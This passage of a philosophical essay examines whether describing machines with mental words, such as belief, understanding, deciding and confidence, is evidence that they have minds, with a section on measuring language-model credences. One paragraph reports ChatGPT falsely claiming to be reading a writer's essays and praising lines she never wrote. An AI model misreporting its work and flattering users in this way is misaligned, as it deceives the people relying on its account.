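Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, built a theory of mind on that requirement. *Intentional Systems* (1971), his starting point, discussed systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. McCarthy described Dennett's views as very similar to his own. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you work out what it will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it will do what its designers meant it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and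 you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

Most philosophers would accept that this strategy works. Dennett's distinctive claim is that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. He wrote that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He applied the strategy to chess computers, clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked. The word "voluminously" matters because one or two predictions about a thing are far fewer than the strategy yields about people.

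In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to show that believing is not just a matter of how others find it convenient to treat you. He used pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each had ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, with varying amounts of random error added. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, you can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole message is far shorter than 900. When errors have scrambled the picture completely, the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

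Dennett then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Mathematicians have shown that an enormous arrangement of these cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so one could in principle play chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the arrangement perfectly, but she would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she guessed that it was playing chess, she could just work out White's best move. She would make some mistakes, since the program might play badly, but Dennett called the reduction in work "stupendous". He thought that we avoid the same kind of work whenever we predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

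This is a good reply to Searle's worry about hurricanes. Although an observer may choose which pattern to look for, whether it exists is not up to her. She can say that a hurricane wants to reach Florida, but if this doesn't help her forecast its path better than watching the wind would, she has found no pattern of wanting. Dennett made the same point about astrology, noting that people have become rich by selling its patterns to others but nobody has become rich by betting on them.

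Dennett left the choice between some interpretations to the observer. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. Dennett argued that even if Brown is right, Jones may count his own failure as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thought there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. McCarthy had expected radically different but equally good interpretations to be rare in practice, as they are for ciphers. If Dennett is right, a successful ascription shows that somebody's behaviour has a pattern, but not that it is the only one.

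### What successful prediction is evidence for

A visitor watching an unfamiliar machine make legal chess moves wonders whether it is playing to win or choosing moves at random. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out about nine in ten of the legal moves, so if there are 30, she can narrow them down to three. If a machine playing to win would choose one of her three 90 percent of the time, and a machine moving at random would do so 10 percent of the time, each correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of playing to win. Three correct predictions in a row have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729.

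Her success at predicting the moves is strong evidence, and it would be just as strong if she had written them down without mentioning what the machine wanted. A hundred visitors who said that the machine wanted to win but predicted nothing would add no evidence. Their way of speaking can at most suggest a hypothesis to test.

Her evidence favours a machine that plays to win over one that moves at random. It doesn't favour a machine that really wants to win over one that merely calculates good moves, because both would make the same moves, so the likelihood ratio is 1. On Dennett's view these are not two different possibilities, because wanting to win amounts to calculating good moves in a reliable and sufficiently varied way. Whether predictive success is evidence of a mind therefore depends on whether his account of the mind is right, which no number of correct predictions can settle.

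### Two locomotives and a very large table

Searle and Dennett argued in The New York Review of Books in June 1982 about whether a brain contributes anything beyond control of the body. Dennett called whatever enables a brain to control a body its "control powers", and Searle had agreed in conversation that a suitable computer could in principle have all of them. Dennett replied that if the brain's additional powers were physical, they must have physical effects, and he asked what the powers did if those effects never showed up in what the person did or said. He argued that anything with all the causal powers of oxygen is oxygen, so anything that did everything a brain does to control a body would be a working brain.

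Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance while working on different principles. Likewise, two systems could behave the same way even if only one of them has mental states. As for the missing effects, he said that feelings of thirst and visual experiences are real features of the brain, just as liquidity is a real feature of water.

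The locomotive example shows that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which Dennett had no reason to deny. It doesn't show that mental states belong to the mechanism, since both locomotives really do pull the train. A machine that does everything an understanding person does will understand if understanding is like pulling the train, but may not if it is like running on steam. Searle has a strong case that thirst depends on the mechanism, because thirst seems to be more than a way of behaving. The case is less clear for understanding a story about a restaurant, where he relied on the Chinese room.

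The philosopher Ned Block gave a cleaner example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), similar to one that Claude Shannon and McCarthy himself had described in 1956. Only a finite number of sensible conversations can take place in, say, an hour. In Block's example, programmers have written them all down and stored them in a machine. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but Block held that it has no intelligence, because it only looks things up.

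This is a problem for Dennett because his definition implies that the machine believes things. Anyone who treated it as a rational speaker would predict its replies well, so the pattern is there. McCarthy's criteria cover a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour, but they might not exclude it either. The machine's state is its place in the table, and we could assign to each place the beliefs that an intelligent speaker would have at that point in the conversation. A defender of either view has to accept that the table has beliefs or else require something of the mechanism, in which case predictive success is no longer enough to justify ascribing beliefs.

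Block's machine is a much weaker objection to using prediction as evidence, because nobody could build it. If a person could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns could go in 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, ways, and the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So when an actual machine replies sensibly through a long and unpredictable conversation, we can be sure that it isn't using a complete table. A short list of known questions does pose a difficulty for behavioural tests of machines, because anyone can store the answers. Block's example shows that a machine could converse sensibly without understanding, but it gives no reason to think that this happens often.

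### The pragmatic case for language models

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have made this argument practical. They learn by predicting words in vast amounts of text, and no user could work out their replies from the billions of numbers inside them. McCarthy expected mental words to be most useful in just this situation. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the case by researchers in Leiden, argues that nobody can observe understanding directly, in people or in machines. On this view, we ascribe understanding to other people because it lets us predict what they will do while ignoring the complexity of their brains, and we may have the same reason to ascribe it to a language model.

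Their examples are modest. A user can ask a model whether it knows how to do something, explain an error by saying the system confuses one thing with another, or ask how strongly it believes its answer. They added that a physical model works better than a mental one for landing a rover on Mars.

Dennett held that belief is an objective pattern, which an observer can look for and fail to find. Van Dijk and colleagues claimed less. They concluded that whether we ascribe mental states to a thing depends on how much practical value this has for us, not on whether the thing actually has those states. An ascription defended in this way can't be evidence that a model understands, because its defenders don't claim that it describes a fact about the model.

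They also counted as valuable the consolation or sense of relationship that people might get from virtual friends and programs that imitate dead relatives, though they found such uses worrying and did not recommend them. Usefulness can count as evidence only if it can fail when the description is wrong. Comfort is a real benefit, but unlike prediction, it does not meet this condition. A widow may find it consoling to think that a program understands her grief even if it doesn't, and even if the thought doesn't help her predict its replies.

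Van Dijk and colleagues' claim that we can only go by outward behaviour is too strong for language models. Earlier in the same paper, they reported research that looked inside such models, including a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game that turned out to represent the state of the board. They saw no conflict, since a pragmatist can welcome research on mechanisms, and they expected scientists to be more reluctant than ordinary users to ascribe mental states. A scientific explanation has to fit other accepted theories and cover a wide range of cases, and a description that helps someone ask a chatbot a better question may do neither.

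Users can still check whether such a description works for them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent. Asking how strongly the model believes something is useful if about 90 of the answers are right, and misleading if only 60 are. A person who thinks the model believes nothing can run the same check and rely on the same figures.

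## Whether the words are meant literally

People who defend mental words for their usefulness need not mean them in the ordinary sense. But some speakers do mean them that way, and Searle's point about metaphor doesn't apply to them. We can start to identify these speakers from AI researchers' replies to Searle.

### What AI researchers said they meant

According to Searle, Newell and Simon claimed that computers have exactly the same understanding as people. Roger Schank claimed much less. In his 1980 commentary, he conceded that his programs did not yet truly understand and placed himself in the weak AI camp, though he hoped to move to the strong side. He also said that, unlike most of his colleagues in AI, he did not ascribe beliefs to thermostats, car engines or computers.

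Schank gave two reasons for denying that the programs truly understood, and they don't fit together well. He said that the programs were unfinished, and that they did not understand in the sense that means "true empathy of feeling and expression". More work might be enough if the programs are merely unfinished, but if understanding takes empathy, a man who follows the instructions for assembling a bookcase may not understand them either. When Schank and Abelson wrote in 1975 that SAM could use scripts to understand, they probably meant something weaker, like filling in what a story leaves out, but readers couldn't have known this from the sentence alone.

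His denial is better evidence than the earlier ascription. He knew the programs as well as anyone, said which sense he meant, and had strong reason to claim more for them if he could.

Robert Wilensky accepted "understand" of a computer more easily than "believe", and "believe" more easily than "love". He thought his unease grew with how subjective a state is, roughly how much it involves feeling something, and not with intentionality, since knowing and loving are both about something. He used this against Searle, arguing that the Chinese room would be just as persuasive if the man inside were simulating vague anxiety, which isn't about anything. He concluded that the example shows nothing about intentionality in particular.

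Wilensky's ordering is also a clue to what people mean. Most philosophers hold that a person who knows it is Tuesday also believes it. Someone who will say that a computer knows what day it is, but not that it believes it is Tuesday, is probably using "know" in a thinner sense, roughly that the computer has the information and can supply it. This sense is hardly figurative any more, but it isn't quite the one that applies to people.

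### Turing's prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing did not offer this future usage as evidence that machines would think. At the start of the same article, he considered settling whether machines can think by finding out how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think". He rejected this because it would leave the question to an opinion poll, which he called absurd, and proposed his conversational test instead.

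A change in how people use a word can look like a change in what they believe. In 1900 a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, and we now call machines computers because the word has acquired a new meaning. By contrast, many eighteenth-century scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and their successors accepted them because the evidence had improved, while "stone" and "fall" kept their meanings. Talk of thinking machines may spread only because "thinking" has acquired a new meaning, and we would then learn nothing new about the machines from it. If it spreads because of a discovery about the machines, the evidence lies in that discovery.

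Some of the change so far is clearly in what the word "think" means. Engineers speak of "thinking" models, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes as producing step-by-step reasoning that the system then summarises for the user. A user can say that such a model thought for forty seconds without expecting to be contradicted, because everyone understands that it spent forty seconds producing those steps. Her remark matches the wording of Turing's prediction, but only because "thought" has another sense here.

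A third possibility is that the machines change. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement. He said that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. On this view, adding machines are too unlike people for the word to apply, and nobody had to take one apart to find out that they don't think. If somebody built a machine enough like a person, people could say that it thinks without changing what they mean by the word. In the same way, "Nobody has run a mile in under four minutes" was true in 1953 and false a year later, though its meaning had not changed.

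It is hard to say how much likeness is enough, and in what respects. Wittgenstein added that we also say that dolls think, and no doubt spirits too. In their commentary on Searle's article, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher observed that ordinary people can make sense of ascribing mental states to angels and disembodied souls, but not to thermostats. A thermostat at least has a body, so people can't be going by physical likeness alone. They also aren't always serious when they say such things. A man who says that an angel knows his thoughts usually means it, but a child who says that her doll is thinking may be playing.

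### Fruit flies that decide

Scientists also apply mental words to unlikely things, and the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we should take these words literally. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about her book, she gives examples from the scientific literature: fruit flies and plants make decisions, slime moulds and neurons have preferences, and bacteria converse. She considers only peer-reviewed research and leaves out popular science, such as Richard Dawkins's talk of selfish genes.

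In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor distinguished four ways to interpret such sentences:

| View | What "the fly decided" means | Whether it can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Nothing, because the word makes sense only of people | No |
| Metaphor | The fly did something that resembles deciding | Not if we take the words at face value |
| Technical | The fly did something else that scientists also call "deciding" | Yes, but not in the sense that applies to people |
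| Literal | The fly did the same kind of thing as people do when they decide | Yes |

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold the nonsense view. Figdor rejects the nonsense, metaphor and technical views and accepts the literal one. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she calls the technical view the strongest competitor to her own.

Figdor claims that scientists who write that flies decide are saying something that could be true, in the same sense as when they write that people decide. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that flies decide. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she says the new uses may all be bad science and therefore false.

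Figdor's positive argument relies on mathematical models. The periodic table gave chemists an objective way to decide what counts as a given substance, whatever it looks like. She thinks models that fit both people and other creatures are starting to do the same for mental words.

Fruit flies are a good test of this. Psychologists explain many quick human choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If *v* is the average strength of the evidence, *a* is the distance to each threshold, and the noise has a standard size, then:

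probability of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time taken = (a / v) × tanh(av)

With a threshold of 2, the model predicts 98 percent correct choices in an average of 1.9 seconds when the evidence is strong (*v* = 1), and 69 percent in 3.8 seconds when it is weak (*v* = 0.2). Shamik DasGupta, Clara Ferreira and Gero Miesenböck at Oxford (2014) trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour, then let them choose between that concentration and another. When the two concentrations were close, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model would predict.

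The timings and errors are evidence that flies and people have something in common, because a fly that turned at random would not slow down for the harder choices. Using the word "decision" to describe what the fly does adds no further evidence.

The equations don't settle what the word refers to, either. They also describe a speck of dust in water that drifts on a slow current between two walls while the water molecules jostle it. When the current is weak, the speck takes longer to reach a wall and more often ends up at the upstream one, but nobody thinks the speck decides. Figdor could fairly answer that the fly, unlike the speck, has evidence about something, namely an odour. But then somebody has to judge what counts as evidence before applying the model, and people who disagree about whether flies decide may disagree about that too. In *Why I am not a literalist*, Drayson (2020) objects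 that Figdor's scientific claim depends on controversial interpretations of modelling. She adds that even if the claim were correct, it would not show that mental words are undergoing radical conceptual change.

Others, including García Rodríguez (2020) in *Reply to Figdor*, object that Figdor assumes what she needs to prove. She makes much the same objection to people who call the new uses metaphorical. Both sides have a point. If two people disagree about whether "decide" in its ordinary sense can apply to a fly, neither can settle this by pointing out that scientists apply it to flies.

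The argument is harder to accept for a machine. Suppose an engineer builds an automatic door with a noisy sensor and a circuit that adds up the readings until they reach one threshold for "somebody is there" or another for "nobody is there". The door takes longer to open for a small child than for a crowd of adults, because the child gives a weaker signal. It fits the model's equations better than any fly does, because the engineer designed it to, and its readings really are evidence of whether somebody is there. If fitting the model is enough to count as deciding, this door literally decides when to open.

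Searle would have thought this absurd. Figdor could accept it, because she regards the restriction of mental words to living things as empirical and, given advances in AI, perhaps temporary. Or she could say that making a decision involves more than one model captures. Neither answer would allow her to conclude that a chatbot understands, because psychologists have no comparable equation for understanding a story.

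### How confident a language model is

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how scientists extended cognitive terms from apes and birds to bees, plants and bacteria, and proposes that people who study AI should learn from that work. One cognitive term already common in research on language models is *credence*, which means a degree of confidence in a proposition. Researchers express credences as numbers, such as 75 percent confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

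In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google Research concluded that researchers who ascribe credences to language models generally mean it literally. They found it plausible but unproven that the models have credences, and thought the methods researchers use to detect them were open to serious doubt.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean these ascriptions literally, first because researchers support them with measurements, as people do when they think there is something to measure. They also argue that "The model is 75 percent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is not shorthand for the probability the model gives to some next word, since researchers ascribe confidence in claims about films and much else, not only in claims about which word comes next. Nor, they argue, is it shorthand for a number that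 engineers have tuned until 75 percent of the answers carrying it are right. Many researchers want models to be *honest* about their confidence, and worry that a model could get the numbers right merely by imitating a person who is good at judging odds. That worry makes sense only if the numbers are supposed to represent something more than how often the answers are right.

This argument works well for the researchers who say they want honesty, but less well for the rest. Keeling and Street themselves quote a team that offered a model's probabilities only as "a kind of confidence measure", which sounds like hedging. They also acknowledge that some researchers may not mean such ascriptions literally.

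When Keeling and Street ask whether these models have credences, they set aside what the models say about themselves, because training teaches models to reproduce the way people talk. They think it more promising to argue that credences best explain a model's abilities, such as finding its way around a simulated environment by typed commands. But statistical patterns in language might explain these abilities instead. Researchers have also trained a second network, called a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true, and the probe does better than chance. Keeling and Street point out that the probe could also do this if the model had desires that happened to match the truth. Also, information about what is true or false need not come in degrees, as credences do.

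They examined three methods of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. But each word of the answer comes from a weighted random draw, so a model that answers "75 percent" might have answered "90 percent" on another try.

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The trouble is that the counts depend on the *temperature*, a setting that users can change. The model gives each possible next word a score *x*, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly differences in score affect the lottery:

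probability of a word = e^(x/T) / (sum of e^(x/T) over all words)

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "Fincher" with a score of 2 and "Tarantino" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "Fincher" about 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 percent of the time, and at 2, 62 percent, although nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all possible words. Even then, they find no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches a credence.

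The third method is to read the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". Suppose a researcher asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives 50 percent to "Yes", 10 to "Absolutely", 20 to "No", 12 to "Probably" and 8 to irrelevant words like "triangle". If only "Yes" counts, the model's credence is 50 percent. If "Absolutely" counts too, it is 60 percent. If we consider only clear affirmatives and denials, it is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. None of these calculations accounts for "Probably", and a slight rewording of the question can change the figures.

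Suppose a researcher sets the temperature to 0.5, gets "Fincher" 88 times in 100, and reports that the model is 88 percent confident that Fincher directed the film. She means this literally. If the model has no credences, her report is false, even though Fincher did direct the film. It is also unwarranted, because she could have got 62 by changing the temperature. If the model happened to have a credence of 88 percent, her report would be true but still unwarranted.

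Her report is also no evidence that the model has credences at all. Her method produces a percentage for anything that gives varied results, including a loaded die that lands on six 88 times in 100, and nobody thinks the die is confident of a six. She would have reported a credence whether or not the model had one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. This is also why talk about doors is not evidence, and it applies here even though she isn't speaking metaphorically.

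A literal ascription can be good evidence when it depends on the facts. If a vet examines a limping dog and says it is in pain, the owner learns something, because the vet would probably have said otherwise about a healthy dog. Experts on language models are less helpful to an outsider because they disagree about what to look for. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. When one expert says that a model understands and another denies it, an outsider may learn more about the experts' philosophies than about the model.

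### From answering questions to having beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever trust ordinary descriptions more than Keeling and Street do. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that such a broad claim is unusual, since most commentators argue about particular mental capacities.

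They begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion, and argue that these are not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They then infer other mental capacities, on the grounds that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They refuse to start from low-level facts about how a model computes. In their view, it is a fallacy to dismiss a model as "just" a predictor of words, and one could as easily dismiss a person as just a collection of cells.

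Much depends on what "answered" means. In a weak sense, a machine answers a question if it prints an answer, which anyone can observe. But SAM did this when it printed "Lobster", and so does a quiz contestant who guesses "Madrid" without knowing. In a stronger sense, only somebody who knows the answer can answer, so the claim that ChatGPT answered is more than a simple observation. Cappelen and Dever can reasonably reply that nobody guesses correctly thousands of times on unfamiliar questions. That is a much better argument, but the evidence in it is how often the machine is right rather than the verb people use to describe what it does.

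Cappelen and Dever have also argued that philosophers need to rethink their theories of language, which centre on human speakers, to explain how a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić object that this is unnecessary, because words can mean something that nobody had in mind. They imagine a doctor who means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse carries out a test on a patient and can fairly say she followed instructions, although the doctor never meant to give her any. Similarly, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a true English sentence when a chatbot produces it, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it.

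If that is right, a meaningful and true reply does not by itself imply that whatever produced it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the doctor's message was a slip, whereas a chatbot regularly produces apt sentences, and that this needs explaining. It does, but Stone and Stojnić think social conventions and mechanical processing can explain the meaning without a mind, though they don't claim to have proved that chatbots lack one.

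Their account also allows a chatbot's mental ascriptions to itself to be false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It then praised lines she had never written, and Stone and Stojnić report that it had not retrieved the essays. The reply was false because "reading" had its ordinary meaning.

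## Arguing from likeness to a mind

People can argue that a chatbot probably understands because it resembles a person who does, whatever verb they use to describe its behavior. Searle's remark about metaphor does not affect this argument from analogy, but some likenesses support an inference much better than others.

### Ornament and inference

When a poet calls a woman's arms pale swans, the comparison points out that the two look alike, and readers infer nothing further. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, call this a mere-appearance match. They define an analogy as a comparison in which two things share a system of relations, whether or not they look alike. A student who hears that a cell is like a factory guesses that the cell takes in resources to keep itself going and to make its products, and that guess could be wrong.

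Gentner and Jeziorski's model of good practice is the French scientist Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 compared heat passing through an engine to water going over a fall. In both cases the power depends on how much falls and how far, and for heat the distance is the difference in temperature. Carnot knew that the power of a waterfall is proportional to its height, and he asked whether heat falling from 100 degrees to 50 would likewise yield as much power as the same heat falling from 50 to 0. He left the question open, and the answer turned out to be no. In modern terms, 100 joules of heat can yield at most about 13.4 joules of work over the upper fall and 15.5 over the lower one. Carnot got the question from the analogy, but answering it required studying heat itself. Gentner and Jeziorski therefore treat such inferences as conjectures that have to be checked separately.

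In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features in such a comparison into known likenesses, known differences and features not yet checked in the less familiar thing. She held that the likenesses support a conclusion about an unchecked feature only if they are causally connected with that feature in the more familiar thing and the known differences include nothing essential to that connection. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), also wanted the arguer to state the connection and give some reason to think it could hold more widely.

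SAM, the restaurant program, shows why the connection between understanding and answers matters more than the number of likenesses. A person who hears about John's dinner says that he ate lobster because she has understood the story, whereas SAM gave the same answer by matching the story to a stored script. The argument has some force for someone who has seen only the answers and hasn't been able to check whether SAM understands. But someone who has read the program knows that SAM differs from a person in how it produces the answers, which is the connection the argument relies on, and needs a reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

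Two other rules from Gentner and Jeziorski apply to analogies with minds. An analogy is no stronger if the two things compared look alike or are causally connected. Suppose Ida pushes Sam into a tree, and Flipper pushes Shamu into a buoy. The two events are analogous, but the analogy would be no stronger if the first had caused the second.

### Other people

The classic argument of this kind is John Stuart Mill's, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Mill observed that changes in his own body lead to feelings, and those feelings lead to outward behaviour. A man who burns his hand, for example, feels pain and cries out. In other people, Mill could observe the burn and the cry but not the pain. He concluded that they feel pain too, because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings.

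The usual objection is that Mill generalised from one instance, since he had observed the whole sequence in only one person. Someone who opened one parcel in a warehouse and found a violin would be rash to conclude that all the others contained violins too. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked how anyone could generalise from one case so irresponsibly, although he was discussing how people know what the word "pain" means.

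In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill pointed out that one instance is sometimes enough to generalize from. When a chemist reports the properties of a new substance, people expect every other sample to have them, whereas no number of black crows makes it certain that all crows are black. But we generalize from the chemist's sample because samples of other substances have proved uniform. Nobody has checked in the same way whether one person's feelings are a guide to another's.

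A better defence treats Mill's argument as a search for the best explanation. My neighbour has nerves like mine, which developed in the same way, and she cries out when she burns herself. It would be very odd if those nerves produced pain in me but something quite different, with the same effects, in her. This defence depends on both parts of Mill's comparison, the bodies and the behaviour, and a chatbot shares only some of the behaviour.

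Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, suggest attributing consciousness by default on the basis of behaviour alone. Astronomers assume, until they have evidence otherwise, that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober likewise ask us to assume that we are not special among beings capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. If aliens arrived in spaceships and only human beings were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky. Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for machines designed to resemble us, though the same reasoning would seem to cover clever machines.

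### The robot, the dog and the ape

Searle himself made inferences from likeness. In his answer to what he called the "combination reply", for example, he said he would have attributed a mind to a robot with a computer in its skull until he looked inside. He went further than his critics had asked, saying that the computer's brain-like shape and simulated synapses were irrelevant because appearance and behaviour would be enough, "pending some reason not to". He thought we would assume that mental states like ours caused the robot's behaviour, and that something inside it could produce them.

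He compared this with how people think about apes, monkeys and dogs. According to Searle, we find it natural to ascribe mental states to them for roughly two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. These are the same two reasons Mill gave. So Searle must have given some arguments from likeness weight. He thought that they create a presumption, which a discovery about the mechanism can remove.

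John Marshall, a neuropsychologist who commented on the 1980 article, thought that chimpanzees looking like us was a weak basis for so large a conclusion. He expected that reaching it would take intricate reasoning and careful experiments. He cited work by Guy Woodruff and David Premack, who let chimpanzees see where food was hidden and then put them with a trainer who would keep it for himself. Some of the animals eventually learned to mislead the trainer. Even that leaves room for doubt, since an animal might learn over many trials which gesture gets it the food without any idea of what the trainer believes.

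Marshall also recalled that people had looked at the same animals and drawn the opposite conclusion. Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, could see that dogs have noses as people do, yet he wrote in 1636 that sounds make animals act the way weights drive the wheels of a clock, and that animals do not know what they are hearing.

By Gentner and Jeziorski's standards, a nose is a matter of appearance and adds nothing to the analogy. Searle could answer that he cared about noses only as a sign of the underlying "causal stuff" that produces mental states, which would be a relevant likeness. But since he didn't know which features of the brain produce those states, he couldn't say how far a dog shares them, let alone a machine. Searle allowed that a mind could be made of silicon, and Marshall asked how he would ever recognise one except through an abstract description of what it had in common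 with ours. It's a good question because strong AI claims to supply such a description.

The "other-minds reply", which came from Yale, was that Searle knows other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, and a computer could in principle pass the same tests, so he must ascribe understanding to both or neither. Searle thought this deserved only a short answer. He said the issue was what he ascribes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that it can't be just running a program and producing the right output, because those can occur without understanding.

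This answers anyone who thinks that understanding is nothing more than passing the tests, but not someone who asks only when it is reasonable to believe that a machine understands. Searle added that a science of the mind presupposes that minds are real and knowable, as physics does with physical objects, but this doesn't tell us how to know them. His remarks about dogs are more useful, because they show that behaviour isn't our only evidence of other people's minds, since we also know that other people are built as we are.

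*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) revives the reply for a machine that no interaction could distinguish from a person. Anyone who denies that the machine is conscious must appeal to something outside the interaction, which the paper takes to be a metaphysical commitment. It also argues that anyone who suspends judgement about the machine should suspend judgement about people too. But many facts outside an interaction are not metaphysical. My neighbour had human parents, and a company trained the machine to sound like her. Both facts bear on how to explain what each says, so we can consistently be sure that the neighbour is conscious and unsure whether the machine is.

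### Whether the Chinese room is an analogy

If metaphor and analogy prove nothing, that may also weaken Searle's own argument. In *The brain is a computer and the mind is its program*, a linguistic study of the dispute, Beger (2020) describes the Chinese room as a "metaphorical analogy". Searle matching Chinese symbols by rule corresponds to a computer running its program, and Searle answering questions about English stories corresponds to a mind. The reader notices how the two cases differ and concludes that programs and minds differ in the same way.

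This is a good description of how the story persuades people, but Searle's main argument doesn't need the comparison. Strong AI holds that whatever runs the right program understands. Searle imagines running the program himself and understanding nothing, so in the story he is a counterexample. In the same way, one woman who can recite the highway code but can't drive refutes the claim that everyone who can recite it can drive, whether or not she resembles other learners. A rule against arguing from likeness doesn't affect such arguments, because a counterexample only has to be a case that the general claim covers and gets wrong.

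However, the counterexample works only if nothing in the room understands Chinese. Defenders of the "systems reply" say that the man doesn't understand it but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also argued that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it processes information. Beger counts the stomach as Searle's second analogy. It is better read as an attempt to show that his opponents' principle has an absurd consequence, and that argument again doesn't depend on stomachs resembling computers.

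Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett attacked the Chinese room in *The Mind's I* (1981), partly by questioning its details. They thought the picture of a man with some bits of paper hides how enormous and fast a program that could really converse in Chinese would have to be. This would be a serious flaw if the room were meant as a likeness of a computer. In a counterexample, size and speed matter only if they lead us to misjudge whether anything in the room understands. We might well misjudge this, since nobody has come across such a system.

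Searle did rely on likeness in his next step. Having argued that the program isn't enough for understanding, he concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing, because it "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing." The counterexample alone doesn't establish this, because the computer might have had something the man lacked, and Searle granted that a machine with the right causal powers could understand. He had to assume that the man and the computer don't differ in any relevant way. This assumption is reasonable against opponents who had offered nothing but the program, but it makes the claim that the computer has zero understanding less secure than the claim that the program isn't enough.

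### Things made to resemble us

Schwitzgebel and Pober use cases like that of the gopher snake to explain what is special about machines that imitate people. Something that looks like a rattlesnake usually is one, but gopher snakes sound like rattlesnakes when they shake their tails in dry brush, so a rattle is weaker evidence of venom where gopher snakes are common.

In their analysis, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates a further feature, F. The mimic has a similar observable feature, S2. This is mimicry, and not mere resemblance, because the mimic has S2 as a result of a receiver taking S1 as a sign of F and responding to the likeness. Their simplest case is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When people say the word, it normally indicates that they intend to greet somebody. The toy makes the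 sound because children know what it means when people say it, but the toy doesn't intend to greet anyone.

Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to a chatbot that says the capital of California is Sacramento. When people write this, it's a good sign that they know it. But engineers first train a language model to match human text, so its answers would change if the text were different, but not if only the world were different. The best explanation of the answer is therefore that it matches human text, and we can't infer from the answer, without further argument, that the model knows the capital. Their main argument is about consciousness, but this example is about knowledge and extends easily to understanding.

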